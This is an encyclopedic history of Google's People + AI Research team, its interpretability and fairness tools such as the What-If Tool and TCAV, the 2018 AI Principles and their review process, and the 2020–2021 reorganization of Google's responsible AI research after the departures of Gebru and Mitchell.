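# Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR) and its place in Google's responsible AI organization

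## PAIR and the AI Principles, 2017 to 2018

People + AI Research (PAIR) is a team at Google that studies how people understand and use artificial intelligence. Most of its work concerns machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. PAIR publishes research, writes guidance for designers and engineers, and releases free software for inspecting datasets and models. The team started in July 2017. In June 2018, Google published its AI Principles, which set out what AI the company would and would not build, and assigned people outside PAIR to apply them.

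Google uses the term "responsible AI" for both PAIR's work and reviews under the AI Principles, which makes the two easy to confuse. Product teams can choose whether to use PAIR's tools, whereas a review can lead a team to change or drop its product.

### The launch of PAIR

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, senior scientists at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research labs, launched PAIR with a short blog post on 10 July 2017. The two had met at IBM and run a startup together before Google hired them, as Viégas recalls in Google's *Fernanda Viégas puts people at the heart of AI*. They specialized in data visualization, and PAIR's early software reflects that. Google's profile of Viégas also names a third co-founder, the user-experience researcher Jess Holbrook. Holbrook did not sign the launch post, but Google Design's *Design Is Smart* describes him as PAIR's co-lead.

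PAIR had 12 full-time staff, according to Engadget's *Google’s ‘PAIR’ project wants AI and humans to get along*. 9to5Google reported the same number and said that PAIR was part of Google Brain and would work with product groups across the company. PAIR had not been asked to review every AI project at Google and was too small to do so.

In the launch post, *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) divided the team's research goals by audience. For engineers and researchers, they asked how to make machine learning systems easier to build and understand. For professionals such as doctors, farmers and musicians, they asked how AI could support their existing work. For everyday users, they aimed to make machine learning inclusive, and perhaps to find new uses for it by treating AI as a material that designers could work with. They also announced two free tools for examining training data and two visiting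 academics, Brendan Meade of Harvard and Hal Abelson of MIT.

PAIR also had a commercial side. Vanian (2017), in *This Is How Google Wants to ‘Humanize’ Artificial Intelligence*, presented it partly as a search for more compelling uses of AI, at a time when companies like Google wanted the technology to produce entirely new products as well as improve old ones. This fits the launch post, which covers new applications as much as fairness. The post contains no rules for products and no procedure for checking them.

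PAIR influenced other teams by working alongside them. *Identifying the intersections* (Holbrook, 2019) describes a program in which PAIR placed user-experience staff inside a machine learning research group for three months, so that someone focused on human needs was present while the scientists built their models. The program was a collaboration in which those staff could argue for changes but had no veto.

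### The AI Principles of June 2018

Google released its AI Principles during a dispute over its military work. The company had a contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret drone footage. More than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter when Shane and Wakabayashi published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and the count had passed 4,000 when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a clear policy against ever building technology for war.

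That April, Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told a staff meeting that the company was drafting ethical principles. According to accounts relayed in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018), she was sorry Google had signed the Maven contract without such principles and promised no similar work until they existed. Dozens of workers resigned in May. Google then decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the Principles (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Eight years later, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) uses the episode as the example of staff making Google's management reverse course.

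The document has two parts. In the first, Google set out seven objectives against which it would assess AI applications:

1. Be socially beneficial. Google would proceed where the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender, income, ability or belief.
3. Be built and tested for safety, with monitoring after release where appropriate.
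4. Be accountable to people, through chances for feedback, explanation and appeal, and under human control.
5. Incorporate privacy design principles, including notice, consent and control over data.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and share knowledge responsibly.
7. Be made available for uses that accord with these principles. Here Google would weigh a technology's main purpose, how unique it is, the scale of its use and the company's own part in it.

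The second part names four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy: technology likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to injure them; surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"; and technology whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Google kept this text until it rewrote the Principles in February 2025.

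The exclusions are less strict than they appear. The first allows Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, which is nearly the same test as the first objective. Kelleher complained that nobody could tell which weapons have injury as their principal purpose, or whose norms on surveillance would count. The complaint is fair, because wording this open leaves much of what the exclusions prohibit to the judgment of whoever applies them.

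It is harder to settle how far the protest produced the Principles. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the start of work on an ethical charter to 2017, before the Maven letter. A Google staff biography, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, also says that Gennai co-authored the Principles in 2017 with "a multi-disciplinary group of experts". Both accounts come from Google and were written after the event, but they are consistent with Greene's remark that drafting was under way. Most likely, a draft already existed, and the protest sped it up and sharpened the part on weapons. Neither account describes what the draft said about weapons before the letter, so the protest's effect on that part is a guess.

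PAIR was at work eleven months before Google published the Principles, and Wattenberg and Viégas mention no charter in their launch post. Google did not create PAIR to carry out the Principles. The connection came later. In the 2020 profile, Google credits Viégas and colleagues with getting people at the company to think about putting the Principles into practice. Viégas's example was a price alert in Google Flights. Users wondered why they should trust it, and designers then reworked it with the help of PAIR's guidebook.

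### Who decides

In December 2018 Google described a formal structure for reviewing new projects, products and deals. Reviewers had already handled more than 100 cases. Google reported that most fitted the Principles, some needed changes, and in a few it held a product back.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* outlines four steps in a review. At intake, a team asks for advice or the reviewers pick out a project themselves, and the reviewers identify which principles apply. They then analyze the possible benefits and harms, using earlier decisions as precedents. Next they recommend tests and safeguards, and the team adjusts its plans. The final step is a decision on whether to pursue the application, and that decision can become a precedent too.

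By 2021 Google described the people behind this process as three tiers. The first was product teams, which had their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The second was a set of review bodies. One of these, the Responsible Innovation team, was a central group available to the whole company, while others covered a single area, such as health or Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to other firms. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives that handled the hardest cases and set policies binding several product areas.

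In 2018 the council backed Google Cloud's proposal not to offer general-purpose facial recognition to customers until the company had worked through the policy questions. It also decided against releasing the code of Google's text-to-speech models because of the risk of misuse. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), the council's options in an escalated case include significantly changing a project or stopping it.

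Most decisions never reach that level, and the best-documented refusal came from the second tier, a Google Cloud committee that reviews products. Google had regarded credit scoring, which predicts who will repay a loan, as a fairness risk since 2017. In 2019 the committee considered building a credit-scoring product and decided against it because it judged that current technology and data could put women, racial minorities and other groups at a disadvantage. It reviewed the question again in mid-2020 and reached the same decision.

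Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reports that in September 2020 a financial firm asked Google Cloud to help it decide whom to lend to. The unit thought that AI credit scoring could grow into a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. A second committee, which reviews custom deals and is known inside Google as "Lemonaid", considered the request. Its members reasoned that the system would have to learn from past lending and so could repeat past discrimination. In October they voted unanimously against the project. They also adopted a policy of turning down every deal that involved creditworthiness until Google could resolve such concerns.

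The committee used its authority to refuse a paying customer in a market that its own business unit wanted to enter, and its decision also bound the unit's future deals. The pause was still in force when Google published its 2021 report, but it was never meant to be permanent. The committee told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to build credit applications someday, once research on unfair bias had caught up. Work like PAIR's might help meet that condition, but a bias tool could not lift the pause by itself.

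Reuters puts the deal committee at about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, while Google describes four senior executives who must all agree. The committee may have changed between the vote and the report, or the four may vote while the others advise, but neither Reuters nor Google explains the difference. The evidence is limited because Reuters relied on interviews with the companies' own ethics chiefs, and Google chose which cases to put in its reports. Google counts its reviews in the hundreds but does not say how many ended in refusal. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent company committees would be welcome but were not realistic, and favored outside oversight.

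### Three teams compared

Google also had a research group on ethics. Margaret Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and began looking for ways to make its development methods fairer. The Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked Mitchell to become their manager, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, told Bloomberg that it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google felt "particularly magnanimous". Timnit Gebru, already well known for work showing that some facial analysis products performed poorly on darker skin, joined as co-lead in September 2018. She and Mitchell ran the team together until Gebru's departure in 2020, and Mitchell's departure followed in 2021.

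Like PAIR, Ethical AI sat in Google Brain. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes the team's subject as the social and ethical ramifications of AI. TWIML's biographical note *Margaret Mitchell* describes its work as both foundational research and putting AI ethics into operation inside Google. The second task depended on persuasion because the team could not simply give instructions. Google took some of its advice and resisted the rest. Mitchell told Bloomberg that even a request to use the more accurate term "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition" needed support from people two levels higher. Gebru described publishing papers outside the company as a way to get traction inside it.

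Google founded Responsible Innovation in 2018, when it announced the AI Principles, to put them into effect. Gennai set up and led the team, which started with half a dozen full-time employees. Its reviewers included ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and human rights specialists. In *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), Gennai says the team defines Google policies, runs the central governance structure and conducts ethical assessments.

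| | PAIR | Ethical AI | Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve how people understand and use AI | Study AI's social and ethical effects and bring ethics into Google's practice | Put the AI Principles into effect |
| Output | Research, software tools, design guidance, teaching material | Research papers, methods for documenting models, internal advice | Assessments, policies, precedents, recommended safeguards |
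| Formal authority | None in Google's descriptions of the review process | None in those descriptions; it advised | Runs reviews and decides ordinary cases; executives decide the hardest |

Responsible Innovation's authority had limits, which Google has described in different ways. According to the outline of the review process, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* says a group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, can make launch decisions. According to the 2020 report, leadership signs off on the agreed safeguards. In all three accounts, the reviewers had a formal role in the decision that PAIR and Ethical AI lacked.

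Whether anyone from PAIR helped write the Principles is unknown. Gennai's biography does not name the other experts in the drafting group. PAIR existed for at least part of the time the group was working, and the accountability objective, which calls for relevant explanations, is close to PAIR's interests. These facts make a contribution possible but are not evidence that PAIR made one.

Its role in reviews is almost as unclear. The 2021 report mentions PAIR only among tools and resources, and its governance chart does not include the team. However, reviewers could consult experts from anywhere in Google, and the company did not publish their names, so PAIR staff may well have advised on particular cases. The clearest published link is through data cards, which Dixon and Terry (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, count among PAIR's work. When Google's translation team built a dataset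 for studying gender bias, members of Responsible Innovation checked it against the Principles and recommended publishing a data card, a short structured document on how the team had made and tested the dataset. A designer from the research organization that by then included PAIR helped produce the card.

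## PAIR's tools in Google's published practices, 2018 to 2020

In June 2018, Google published its AI Principles, which reviewers used to judge particular projects. At the same time, it posted the Responsible AI Practices, a web page of technical advice for people who build machine learning systems. The Practices covered the same kind of problem as PAIR's tools.

### The Responsible AI Practices

The Practices began with general engineering advice and then covered fairness, interpretability (the study of why a model gives its outputs), privacy and security. *Google Is the Latest to Recognize Value of Adopting Ethical Standards* (2018), a summary from the same month by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the original headings. Under fairness, Google told developers to set concrete goals, use representative data, check for unfair bias and analyze performance. Interpretability had seven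 headings, including one on understanding the trained model.

A March 2019 copy of Google AI's *Responsible AI Practices* gives the general advice to look at the raw data where possible, track several metrics, test each component and keep monitoring after release. Google also warned against treating correlation as causation. For example, a model may learn that people who buy basketball shoes are taller on average, but buying the shoes does not make them taller.

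All of this was advice, and no published rule required developers to follow it. In December 2018, Google described the Practices as technical recommendations, separate from its new review structure. In *Request for Information (RFI)* (2019), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Google added that some of the practices might not be suitable as formal standards.

Google promised to update the Practices every quarter, and in mid-2019 it said it was doing so. In its 2020 progress report, it promised "regular updates" to parts of its AI website but gave no schedule. A later edition of *Responsible AI practices*, from 2023 at the earliest, has almost the same general advice as the March 2019 copy, often word for word. It adds passages on generative AI and on testing with hostile inputs, as well as newer examples of Google's work.

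PAIR's tools appeared near the advice but were not part of it. *AI and Human Rights* (El Fassed, 2019), a slide presentation on Google's principles, gives the address of the Practices and then lists Facets, the What-If Tool, and model and data cards as tools. PAIR itself is on a closing list of resources. The recommendations that Google sent to NIST two months later link to a TensorFlow tool for measuring performance, a library for simulating attacks and six articles on design, but not to Facets, the What-If Tool or TCAV, PAIR's best-known contribution to interpretability. The later edition includes the What-If Tool among several examples of Google's work at the end of the interpretability section, and two other PAIR projects, the Data Cards Playbook and the AI Explorables, after the general advice.

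Google linked PAIR's tools to whole topics rather than to individual recommendations, so developers had to work out which tool suited which recommendation. Some matches are easy, such as Facets for the advice to examine raw data and the What-If Tool for the advice to compare error rates across groups.

### Facets and the What-If Tool

Facets consists of the two data tools that PAIR released at its launch in 2017. Facets Overview summarizes each feature in a dataset, such as age or country, by showing the range and average of numeric values, the most common categories, and how many values are missing. Facets Dive draws each example as a dot or a small picture, and users can group, position and color these by any feature.

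*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where charting a dataset's features would help. A US government report on how ethnicity affects gender classification used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. A chart of the country feature makes it easy to see which places are present, though somebody still has to notice which are absent.

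Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018, and its website is among PAIR's code projects. The tool includes both parts of Facets and also lets users test a trained model. Users supply the model and some sample data, and can then experiment without writing code. The tool treats the model as a black box, sending it inputs and reading its outputs without examining its internals.

The simplest experiment is to edit an example and run the model again. Wexler and colleagues used census data and a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The network scored one person with a capital gain of $3,411 at 0.336 and predicted low income. Raising the gain to $20,000 increased the score to 0.991 and reversed the prediction.

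The tool can also search the dataset for the most similar example that received a different prediction, which Wexler and colleagues call a counterfactual. Its default measure of distance between two examples, $x$ and $y$, is

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{\text{numeric } j}\frac{|x_j-y_j|}{\sigma_j}+\sum_{\text{categorical } j}p_j\,[x_j\neq y_j]$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$, used to make differences in dollars and years comparable. The bracket equals 1 when two categories differ and 0 when they match. The weight $p_j$ is the chance that two examples drawn from the dataset share a value for that feature, so a mismatch counts more when most people have the same value.

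For the person in the census example, the nearest counterfactual was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of zero. The zero was odd because raising the person's gain had also produced a prediction of high income. A chart of the score across the whole range of gains showed the reason, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The network had learned to associate small gains with low income and large gains with high income, but a gain of zero, which 90% of the people in the data had, did not clearly indicate either.

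Wexler and colleagues also describe two uses of the tool at an unnamed "large technology company", presumably Google, where all six worked. A researcher examining a model in live use found that changing one feature never affected its predictions, because an unnoticed bug had kept that feature from reaching the model. In the other case, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's health measurement and found that faulty code had swapped the first and last readings in the training data. Both cases are good evidence that the tool helps people find mistakes, but its own developers chose them, and neither concerns fairness.

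### A loan decision the tool cannot make

The What-If Tool's fairness controls adjust a model's decision thresholds. For example, if a model scores loan applicants and the lender approves everyone above a threshold, the tool can set a separate threshold for each group and immediately show the effect.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants in group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 in group B, of whom 40 would. The lender first uses one threshold for everyone, then considers a lower one for group B.

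| | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Applicants approved | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 48 | 24 | 32 |
| Share of repayers approved | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 80% | 73% |

An advantage of the single threshold is that 80% of the approved applicants in each group would repay. But a reliable borrower in A has an 80% chance of approval, while an equally reliable borrower in B has only a 60% chance. Lowering B's threshold closes that gap and adds 14 loans, of which 8 would be repaid and 6 would not.

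Overall approval rates would still differ, at 60% and 44%. To equalize them by lowering B's threshold further, the lender would have to approve 60 people in B. At least 20 of them would default, because only 40 people in the group would repay.

The tool offers several of these goals as ready-made settings. "Demographic parity" equalizes overall approval rates. "Equal opportunity" usually means equal approval rates among people who would repay, which the lower threshold achieves. Wexler and colleagues, however, define it by the share of positive predictions that are correct. The single threshold already passes that test, as the last row of the table shows. Users therefore need to check which quantity a setting equalizes before relying on its name.

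The tool can find the thresholds once the user picks a goal, but it cannot show that the goal is the right one. In the Practices, Google asked whether it is fairer to lend to two groups at the same rate or in proportion to how often each repays, and whether either approach is the fairest, but it left both questions open. Inside Google, the power to act on such questions lay with people like the members of the Cloud committee that turned down credit scoring.

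### TCAV

The What-If Tool doesn't look inside a model, so it cannot show which concepts a network has learned. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) addresses that problem. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed it to measure how much a concept people understand, such as stripes, matters to a prediction such as "zebra" (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017).

The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. At every layer, the network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its activations. TCAV trains a simple classifier on the activations at one layer to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The vector for concept $C$ at layer $l$, written $v_C^l$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

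TCAV then takes a zebra picture $x$ and asks whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra":

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

In this formula, $f_l(x)$ stands for the picture's activations at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the function that turns those activations into a score for class $k$. A positive result means that more "stripedness" raises the score. The final TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which this holds:

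$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{n_k^{+}}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of pictures in class $k$, and $n_k^{+}$ is the number of those for which $S_{C,k,l}(x)$ is positive. If it is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. The formula counts only the direction of the effect, so a concept that slightly affects every prediction can score as high as one that strongly affects them.

Any set of pictures will produce a vector, though the vector may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

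Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behavior they could check. They wrote captions on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, sometimes with the wrong word, and trained networks on them. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on the picture and how much on the text. TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, a common alternative that highlights important pixels. The participants identified the more important concept 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

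TCAV also uncovered associations that nobody had deliberately taught the models. In widely used image classifiers, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV showed that a sign of moderate disease influenced predictions of mild disease. The model did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones. A doctor who saw the result wanted the model to give that sign less weight. TCAV helped locate the problem, but correcting it would take further work on the model.

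TCAV is less clearly PAIR's work than the What-If Tool is. The TCAV paper's seven authors include PAIR's founders, Wattenberg and Viégas, and James Wexler, first author of the What-If Tool paper. But Been Kim is the first author, no team name appears in the paper, and Google published the code under TensorFlow's name. TCAV is best described as a collaboration in which PAIR's founders took part.

### The People + AI Guidebook

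Facets, the What-If Tool and TCAV all need data or a model. The People + AI Guidebook is for earlier decisions, and its main readers are designers and product managers. Google's *Responsible AI* reports that the Guidebook launched in May 2019 and had contributions from 40 Google product teams.

The first edition of the Guidebook had six chapters, covering user needs and measures of success, data collection, users' mental models (their beliefs about how a system works), explanation and trust, feedback and control, and errors. Each chapter came with a worksheet for a team to fill in together. PAIR revised the Guidebook in 2021 and added design patterns and case studies.

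The Guidebook and the Practices overlap most on users' beliefs about how an AI system works. Google warned in the Practices that people who get no clear information about a system may invent their own theories of how it works and then use it badly. The Guidebook turned that warning into a design exercise. The reworked price alert in Google Flights is one of the few named cases where PAIR's guidance contributed to a change in a Google product.

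### Who made model cards

A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, how well it performs and what its limits are. Dixon and Terry, PAIR's leaders in 2023, wrote that "PAIR and Google Cloud developed model cards", but the research paper that proposed the idea credits other people.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) has nine authors. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, the leaders of the Ethical AI team, are the first and last. The others are Simone Wu, Andrew Zaldivar, Parker Barnes, Lucy Vasserman, Ben Hutchinson, Elena Spitzer and Inioluwa Deborah Raji. None of the nine co-wrote the What-If Tool or TCAV papers.

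"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a standard document, the model card, with nine sections. According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), these cover the model itself, its intended use, the factors and metrics considered in testing, the training data, the evaluation data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. An important part of the proposal was to report results separately for different groups of people, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some of them. The paper included two completed cards, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

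Google then put the proposal into practice, and by its 2020 report it had published prototype cards for the face detection and object detection features of its Cloud Vision service, as well as the Model Card Toolkit, software that fills in part of a card automatically. Dixon and Terry's sentence fits this later work, since the prototype cards were for Google Cloud products, but they do not say who did which part. Most likely, Mitchell, Gebru and their co-authors originated model cards, and PAIR and Google Cloud helped develop them into a published format. "Developed" is defensible in that sense, but the 2023 post leaves out where the idea came from.

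There was also some overlap in people. Zaldivar later worked on data cards with Mahima Pushkarna, an author of the What-If Tool paper.

Model cards spread well beyond Google. The company's 2020 report names OpenAI and Salesforce among the adopters. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards and found that having a card moderately affected how often people downloaded a model.

### What Google counted as progress

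In its first annual progress report, in 2019, Google counted 79 research papers and 12 new open-source tools. It used the word "tool" loosely, and the 12 include a dataset, a course module, a tutorial and a search engine for datasets, along with the What-If Tool and the Guidebook. Google did not count TCAV among them, but featured it as interpretability research that had led to a tool to help doctors navigate medical images. For 2020, Google reported more than 200 papers and articles and 11 further tools. Two of these, a method for visualizing text models and the Language Interpretability Tool, have pages on PAIR's code site.

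These figures measure what Google produced, not how often product teams used the tools or what changed when they did. The closest thing to a usage figure is Google's statement in 2020 that two dozen internal product pipelines used Fairness Indicators, including some at YouTube, Google Cloud and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Fairness Indicators is a set of tests that Google launched in late 2019 and published through TensorFlow. It compares a model's error rates across groups, much as the What-If Tool does, but developers can run it as part of the process that builds a product.

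Google gave no such figure for any PAIR tool in either report. It said that more than 170,000 people in 195 countries had read the Guidebook and that Stanford and Oxford had included it in their teaching. That is a large readership for a design manual, but it doesn't measure use, and the 40 product teams were contributors to the Guidebook. The evidence of use for the What-If Tool consists of the four teams and eight individuals at Google who tried early versions, and the two debugging cases. Facets may have been used more widely and less visibly, since TensorFlow's data-checking library used Facets Overview for its charts, according to TensorFlow (2020).

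PAIR's tools may have been used even though the figures are missing. People open the What-If Tool to investigate something and then close it, so its use is harder to count than that of a test that runs in a pipeline. Even the Fairness Indicators figure does not show how many problems the tests found or whether anyone fixed them.

The reports also describe six projects in detail to show how Google applied the Principles. The projects include a smart display that recognizes faces, a service that identifies celebrities, and the change that made Google Translate offer both feminine and masculine translations. Google tested the display's face recognition for gender and skin-tone bias over several rounds and tested the celebrity service extensively for fairness. Google did not name a PAIR tool in any of the six accounts.

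## The Ethical AI crisis and the organization under Marian Croak, 2020 to 2023

Between December 2020 and February 2021, the Ethical AI team lost both of its leaders, and Google put most of its responsible AI research under a new executive, Marian Croak. PAIR joined Croak's organization, though the date is uncertain.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

The dispute began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Gebru, Mitchell and colleagues that surveyed the risks of large language models. These models learn to produce text from huge collections of writing, and they tend to repeat the prejudices in it. In November 2020, according to Bloomberg, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of five Google co-authors. Gebru refused and set conditions, writing that if Google could not meet them, she would work out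 a last day at the company.

Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru also wrote to an internal email list for women and their allies, accusing Google of claiming to support diversity without acting on it. Part of the message appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told colleagues that writing more documents would tire them out while nobody listened, and suggested seeking outside pressure on the company. On 2 December, Kacholia told Gebru that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

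Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. He also said that the paper omitted relevant work on reducing bias and that its authors had not allowed the usual time for internal approval. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce that rule evenly. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving in her email but had not given a date, and Google ended her employment at once.

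In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its systems. She had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru, according to a source in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). On 19 February she wrote on Twitter, "I'm fired." In a statement reported in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said she had committed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential documents and other employees' private data.

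On the same day, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit but did not disclose the findings. Dean apologized for how the company had handled it. Google promised to simplify its process for publishing research, adopt new procedures for sensitive departures and tie part of its vice presidents' pay to diversity goals.

### The new organization

Google had announced Croak's appointment the day before, on 18 February. She was a vice president of engineering with more than 200 patents, and her work had ranged from internet telephony to keeping Google's services running. Axios pointed out that none of this work related directly to ethical AI. But in *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (Moghadam, 2021), she said that her doctoral dissertation dealt with the social factors behind bias between groups.

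Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, give Croak's title as Lead for the Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise. Croak reported to Dean, who had defended Gebru's removal, so Dean still oversaw the Ethical AI team, though Kacholia no longer did.

A person familiar with the change told Grant and Bass that Croak would oversee Ethical AI and staff from other fairness teams. Those staff worked on machine learning, computer vision, language processing and fairness products. Business Today's *Google names executive to monitor responsible AI research after staff unrest* reports that Google confirmed 10 teams in total, and adds accessibility, social good and fairness in health algorithms to the subjects. About a dozen of the people involved were scientists who studied AI ethics.

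VentureBeat reported that several members of Ethical AI learned about their new leader from the press. Team member Alex Hanna called the appointment a betrayal that did not address the demands the team had made after Gebru's exit. Croak wanted a more diplomatic conversation in a field that could not agree on whose definition of fairness to use. She said her center would assess AI systems that Google was designing or already using, then work with product groups to reduce possible harms. She did not claim a right to stop a product.

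The center soon became Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology (RAI-HCT). Google says its mission is to conduct research and develop methods, technologies and best practices. The papers featured on the organization's web page include one by Mitchell, Gebru and others that proposes a framework for auditing AI systems inside a company at every stage of development.

### How big it was

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase the group's budget. She gave no timetable, according to Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021). Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute and an organizer of the 2018 walkouts at Google, objected that the company was promising to double a group it had just "very publicly decimated". Dylan Baker, an engineer who worked on ethical AI at Google, said the plan was posturing as long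 as executives could fire people they found threatening.

A year later, Google declined to give a timetable or any figures for growth in staff or funding. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, Tulsee Doshi, the organization's head of product, described its origins. The official figures from these years conflict.

| Source | Teams brought together | People |
|---|---|---|
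| Google's confirmation in February 2021, in Business Today | 10 | Total not given |
| Croak's plan and Google's statement in May 2021, in Tech Brew | 10 | To double to 200 |
| 2021 progress report, by Google | "Dozens" | "Growing to 200" |
| Google blog post of March 2022, by Jana | Not given | More than 200, including Responsible Innovation |
| Doshi in 2022, in Tech Brew | "Five or six" | Google declined to say |

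The counts of teams may use different units, since four small groups under one manager can count as one team or four. Even so, "dozens" is hard to reconcile with the 10 that Google had given twice. A plan to double the staff to 200 implies that the organization had about 100 people in the spring of 2021, so two dozen teams would have had about four people each.

Jana's count of "more than 200" staff includes Responsible Innovation, so RAI-HCT alone had probably not reached 200 by March 2022, although it could have, since the count gives no upper limit. Hanna, who left Google in February 2022, told Tech Brew that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Google also moved its accessibility team out of the organization, which would have reduced the total.

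### When PAIR joined, and who led it

Google's announcement of Croak's appointment does not list the ten teams, and the press reports from that week do not mention PAIR. The best evidence for a date is the CV of Lauren Wilcox, a research manager who co-led PAIR's group. Wilcox lists the PAIR job under RAI-HCT from July 2021, though another part of the CV gives an August start. Wilcox wrote the CV after leaving Google and may have used the organization's later structure for the whole period.

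Other evidence points to an early date. Meredith Ringel Morris, whom Wilcox names as PAIR's director, says she led the team within Google Research's "Responsible AI organization" before moving to Google Brain. In an interview for the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2022), she called PAIR's work a key part of Google's responsible AI effort. The first dated statement of membership from PAIR's leaders came in May 2023, when Dixon and Terry wrote that the team was part of RAI-HCT. PAIR most likely joined in 2021, perhaps by that summer. It could have been one of the original ten teams, but no source confirms this.

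PAIR's founders, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, took up professorships at Harvard in fall 2021 and spring 2022. They planned to give up day-to-day management but still provide strategic direction, according to Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*. That would explain why IEEE VIS's *Capstone Speakers*, a page for a 2021 conference, still called them PAIR's co-leads after Wilcox had started working under Morris.

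Morris had come from Microsoft Research, where she founded a group on accessible technology, and was still leading PAIR in May 2022. A year later, Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry were its co-leads, though the date they took over from Morris is not known. Dixon had been chief scientist at Jigsaw, where he worked on online toxicity, according to Google Research's *Lucas Dixon*. Terry had co-founded a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Waterloo, according to VL/HCC's *Michael Terry*.

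There is no sign of a quarrel between PAIR and Ethical AI. Bloomberg, which interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees and outside researchers, describes Ethical AI's conflicts with Dean, Google's lawyers and the self-driving car company Waymo, but none with PAIR. It also mentions researchers doing other responsible AI work who were more hopeful about their future at Google and would not be quoted. Some may have been in PAIR, but Bloomberg does not identify their teams. The two teams' clearest shared work was on documentation, where Zaldivar and Pushkarna collaborated on data cards.

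### The Learning Interpretability Tool

In its 2021 progress report, Google presented several PAIR projects as part of its responsible AI work. The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) helps developers find out why a model made a prediction. PAIR originally called it the Language Interpretability Tool because it was made for text models. Version 0.4, from November 2021, added features for exploring images and tables.

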